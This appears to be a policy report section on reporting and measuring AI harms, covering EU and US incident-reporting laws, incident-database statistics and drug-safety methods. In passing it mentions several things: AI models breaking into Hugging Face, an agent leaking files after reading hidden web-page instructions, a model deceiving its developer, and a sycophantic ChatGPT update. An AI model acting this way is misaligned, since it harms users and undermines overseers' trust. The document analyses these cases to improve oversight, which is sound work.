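Some measures would help whichever pattern AI harms follow. Others make sense mainly under one.

| Measure | Use against diffuse harm | Use against acute disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to government on models and their use | Show who is exposed | Reveal dangerous abilities before release |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes harm that a company has measured and hidden | Exposes near misses |
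| Technical staff in government | Analyse health and employment data | Investigate failures quickly |
| A legal duty to review new evidence | Forces officials to look at slow harms | Helps keep safeguards up to date |
| Long studies of users | Often the only way to find the harm | Very little |
| Retraining and compensation for lost jobs | Reduce the damage | Very little |
| Power to suspend a model | Limited, since nobody knows when to use it | Could stop a failure from spreading |
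| Security for models and tracking of AI chips | Very little | Make theft and secret training harder |
| Backup systems in hospitals and power grids | Limited | Keep services running |

The first four measures are worth adopting now because they are fairly cheap, don't depend on a forecast, and make later decisions better informed. After reading the reports, voters and legislators could still decide that AI needs no further restrictions.

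The timing of measures that suit only one pattern should be judged separately. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each response to the evidence most relevant to it. Governments can expand retraining when they see job losses, because a scheme that starts a year late can still help many of the people who need it. Security measures should respond to what models can do, before anyone has used those abilities to cause harm, because better security can't recover a model that has already been stolen.

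The case for acting early is also stronger where one failure can cause many others. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harm from delay often multiplies as a failure spreads between connected systems, while the burden of extra safeguards only adds up. This is a good reason to require backup systems for hospitals and power grids before a serious failure. It is a much weaker reason to ban a chatbot feature early when its effects are mild and reversible, because a few years of careful study could prevent a serious mistake.

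## What incident reporting would have to count

Existing reporting laws would mostly catch disasters, because they require companies to report particular events. To find a diffuse harm, officials need to know how many people use a system and how often it harms them. Hardly any law requires companies to supply either number.

### What the current laws catch

Article 73 of the EU AI Act imposes the broadest duty. It covers "high-risk" systems, including software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits. A provider must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The national authorities then notify the European Commission, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

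Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but so far it applies to almost nothing. Amendments published on EUR-Lex in July postponed the rules that define a high-risk system to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendments also send some reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, for example when one company makes both a model and the system built on it.

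Article 55 already requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

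OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not fit the Hugging Face case well, but the code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office still lacked full information months later. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

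American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. For automated vehicles, NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, and the table describes the version of its order that took effect in June 2025.

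| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, from a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | No duty to publish |
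| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control, a catastrophe, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |
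| US crash-reporting order | A crash with an automated driving system, or some driver-assistance systems, in use | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some minor ones | NHTSA | Yes, with some details removed |

Every duty in the table begins with an event that someone can link to an AI system. The company behind the hypothetical chatbot that killed 300 of its 100 million users a year would have no good reason to link any particular death to its product, so it could obey the law and report none of them. California's law excludes such deaths even more clearly, because it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident".

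Loneliness, job losses and the gradual spread of false beliefs also fall outside these laws. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it wants to follow the OECD's framework wherever possible. That framework's wider definition of an incident could cover a slow harm, but only once a provider had noticed it.

Two laws come closer to measuring diffuse harm. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on how their products perform. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither this article nor the code of practice specifies how to analyse such data. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, starting in July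 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. These reports will count something that is usually invisible, but a rise from 10,000 referrals to 20,000 could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress, or that it had twice as many users.

### Why a rising count can hide a falling risk

The same ambiguity affects every count of AI incidents, because the number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

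recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose that in one year a chatbot's use doubles, better safeguards halve the harm per use, and a famous lawsuit makes journalists three times as likely to report a case. The number of recorded incidents triples, even though the total harm hasn't changed.

The two best-known AI incident databases depend on news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what counts as an incident. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 84 percent of the submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically and uses language models to sort it. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The sixfold gap in incidents probably comes mostly from how the two databases find and count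 cases.

A harm has to pass through six steps to reach either database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The report must then be picked up and judged to fit the database's definition. Suppose a dramatic event, such as a fatal robotaxi crash, has a 90 percent chance of passing each step, and a subtle harm, such as a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes, has a 50 percent chance. The dramatic event then has a 53 percent chance of passing all six steps, and the subtle harm has less than a 2 percent chance. The dramatic event is 34 times as likely to appear, although it is less than twice as likely to pass any single step.

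The counts can be misleading even for harms that journalists cover heavily. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries from 2024 and 77 from 2025, an apparent tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can become a separate incident.

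The AIID had the opposite problem. It had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues, using software, estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms. Most of the total came from two entries. Although the database was built to list events, one of these entries was about a statistic from OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

### Estimating poor responses to people at risk

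In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate was a better starting point than the incidents for Mengesha and colleagues, who used it to ask how many American conversations with chatbots involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

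The estimate starts with the number of Americans who used any chatbot. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, and about 18 percent of them were American, which makes 25 million. ChatGPT also received about three quarters of the web traffic to the main generative AI services, which brings the American total for all chatbots to 34 million. The same method gives 243 million for December 2025. If 0.15 percent of these users were at risk, there were about 51,000 such conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 a week in December 2025.

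From OpenAI's published tests of successive models, they then estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60 percent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They applied these shares to every chatbot and added up the monthly results.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a person at risk | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
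| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Poor responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

Total harm, measured by the number of poor responses, rose by about two thirds, while the rate of poor responses nearly halved. Someone who saw only one of these figures might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous or that the problem was going away.

The estimate depends on several strong assumptions. It assumes the 0.15 percent rate held for two years and for every chatbot, although Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. It counts one conversation a week for each person at risk. The figure of 243 million is about 70 percent of the American population, so it probably double-counts many people who use more than one chatbot. OpenAI's tests also used "challenging" conversations, which chatbots presumably handle worse than ordinary ones,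 so 2.4 million and 4 million may both be much too high.

The fall in the rate is more reliable than the totals, because an error that affects both years equally cancels out. But the estimate of the fall relies entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. If a third of the 2025 conversations were with other companies' chatbots, and those hadn't improved, there would have been about 5.1 million poor responses in 2025, and the rate would have fallen only to 0.42. That is still a clear improvement, but the average would hide the chatbots that hadn't improved. Teenagers may be among the users of those chatbots, since many teenagers use companion chatbots designed to agree with the user.

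Yearly totals also don't show how the number of poor responses changed during 2025. If the number of users grew steadily, poor responses would have peaked at roughly 140,000 a week in July. Under the same assumptions, they would have fallen to about 29,000 a week by December, slightly fewer than in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. So although the total was higher in 2025 than in 2024, the weekly number may have returned to its January 2024 level by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

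They classify the trend as "Mitigating", their term for growing exposure with falling harm per use. To test how much this result depended on their inputs, they ran simulations in which each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" received 59 percent of the weight, "Unclassifiable" 32 percent, and "Escalating" 10 percent. The assumed margins of error are rough guesses, so the 59 percent supports modest confidence but is not a measured probability.

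The estimate also measures how often chatbots respond poorly to people at risk, rather than deaths or injuries. Most people who receive a poor response probably don't hurt themselves, and some who receive a good one do, so the estimate doesn't show how many suicides chatbots cause or prevent. Mengesha and colleagues could not make even this kind of estimate for deliberate attacks. They found cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI and hardly anyone reports a failed attack.

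### Six phases, and a check against mandatory reports

When officials can't measure a rate, they may still be able to judge roughly what stage a problem has reached. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health agencies made decisions this way when their case counts were incomplete. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for AI harms:

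1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level, and the harm becomes routine.
5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
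6. Rare and mitigated: cases are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

The fourth phase closely resembles tolerance of a diffuse harm. American road deaths were arguably in this phase for much of the twentieth century and are now in the fifth. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether news reports alone could identify the right phase by comparing the AIID's incidents from 2019 to early 2025 with collision reports from California's DMV. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, so researchers there have a fairly complete count of collisions and the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 reports.

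The correlation between the two series was 0.12, so one accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. When Abraham and colleagues used each series to assign a phase to every month, the results agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent by chance. Allowing for delays in news coverage did not help much.

The DMV and AIID counts would differ even if journalists reported every serious crash, because the DMV counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover and the AIID includes crashes outside California. A news database might still be useful for tracking deaths. But the comparison is good evidence that a monthly count of news stories doesn't measure how often driverless cars crash, and most kinds of AI harm have no mandatory reports to check such a count against.

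Abraham and colleagues think that experts could make up for the weak data by reading the reports and applying what they know about the industry. They tried this themselves and correctly identified Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its departure in 2023 as turning points. But they already knew the history of driverless cars, so their success is weak evidence that a panel of experts could do the same for an unfamiliar harm.

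They classify deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated. After adjusting for media attention and for the popularity of deepfake software, they found that incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. There are three reasons to doubt this result. They measured the software's popularity by how many people had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site that most people who make fake nudes have probably never visited. They link the jump to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, that did not come out until 2023. Their own scoring rule also put the period in the "mitigated" phase, but they overrode it because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the harm.

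The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent may soon provide a test. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and includes systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A fall in the number of news stories next year might only mean that journalists had lost interest. A survey that asked similar groups of teenagers the same questions before and after the ban would be much more informative.

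### What drug safety adds

Drug regulators have dealt with unreliable reports for decades. After thalidomide, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects, and many other countries have similar schemes. These *spontaneous reports* miss most cases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that doctors and patients failed to report about 94 percent of side effects in the typical study.

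Regulators therefore don't treat the number of reports as a rate. They look for a product with an unusually large share of reports about one kind of harm. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

proportional reporting ratio = share of this product's reports that mention the harm / share of other products' reports that mention it

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 complaints about one chatbot, 50 of which mention self-harm, and 19,000 about other chatbots, 190 of which mention it. The shares are 5 percent and 1 percent, so the ratio is 5. Under one widely used rule, a ratio of at least 2 is worth investigating if there are three or more cases and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

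The regulator can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each chatbot. It also doesn't matter if one company's customers complain twice as readily about everything, because that doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the share. But a widely reported lawsuit about self-harm could raise the ratio without any change in the chatbot. And if every chatbot caused the same harm, each would have a ratio of about 1, so the harm wouldn't stand out. A regulator could partly solve this by also comparing chatbots with search engines or social media.

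A high ratio is only a reason to look further, for example with studies of medical records like those on Vioxx. In 2007, three years after that drug left the market, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search the health records of 100 million people. That system, Sentinel, lets researchers compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not.

Nobody could run such a study on chatbots with today's records. A hospital's files list a patient's prescriptions but not how many hours they spent talking to an AI companion. A study would have to combine AI companies' data on use with health services' data on illness, and get the consent of the people involved.

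### Fast reports of events and regular data on rates

To catch both patterns, a reporting system would need companies to report serious events and near misses within days, and to publish figures on use and harm at regular intervals, even when nothing seemed to have gone wrong.

Event reports need enough detail for someone to find the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that reports in public databases rarely have it, because companies don't volunteer sensitive material. If an AI agent emails a customer's private files to a stranger, an investigator needs to know what instructions it received, which tools it could use and how it reasoned. The agent may have visited a web page containing hidden instructions, or its maker may have given it access to files it didn't need. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some of this information in the report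 and requiring companies to keep the rest, such as full activity logs, in case investigators ask for it.

Some failures are too diffuse to be reported as individual incidents. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its ChatGPT models excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI had trouble explaining the change, because several adjustments that each looked helpful may have combined badly. The update could have affected a huge number of conversations without causing a single reportable incident. Regular figures for each version of a model would be much more likely to reveal such a problem, but only if they included a measure of flattery.

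Companies should regularly report the number of users and the time they spend, by age group and model version. They should also report how many users show specified signs of distress or dependence, and how often the model responds badly. These measures should cover whole conversations and, where possible, months of use, since Jiao and colleagues point out that checks on single messages can miss cases like Sewell Setzer's. Independent auditors would need to check the figures. A company that changed its definitions would have to report figures under both the old and new definitions for a while, so that readers don't mistake a change in what it counts for an improvement.

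Company data would still miss people who never use the product, such as a girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys for harms common enough to show up in them. Surveys work less well for rare harms. If 0.15 percent of people are affected, a survey of 2,000 will include about three of them. Neither kind of data would establish causation alone, but researchers could use both to decide where a long study or trial was worth the money.

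### Privacy, cost and liability

The most serious objection is the loss of privacy. Conversations about suicide are among the most private records a company can hold, and people might stop seeking help from a chatbot if they thought officials could read what they wrote. But regular reporting requires only totals, which a company can calculate without handing over any conversations. The company doesn't have to examine every user either, since a random sample of about 256,000 would be enough to estimate a rate of 0.15 percent to within a tenth of its value, with 95 percent confidence. Investigating a particular death does require someone to read the transcript, so access should be much more restricted, with the consent of the user or family where possible and a court order where not.

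Companies also object to the cost, and their complaints about event reporting have some merit. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which leaves important terms vague or undefined. The same failure can also trigger several reporting laws. The European Commission asked for examples of this overlap when it published its draft guidance, and Article 73 already waives most reports from some companies with equivalent duties under other laws. Reporting data regularly could be cheaper for a large company than it sounds, because the sample needed for a given precision barely grows with the number of users. It could be a real burden for a start-up, so it would be reasonable to exempt services with fewer than, say, a million users.

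Liability is harder to deal with, because a company that measures a harm creates evidence against itself. As act legal points out, the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A bereaved family's lawyer may still use what the report contains. Voluntary reporting makes the problem worse. OpenAI had to answer questions about the 0.15 percent figure it published, while a competitor that never counted had nothing to explain. If every large company had to publish the same figures, none could avoid embarrassment by not measuring the harm.

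Some legal protection for honest reports might also help. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme for American pilots to report their own mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could reduce a company's fine for a fault it reported promptly, while still allowing anyone injured by the fault to sue.
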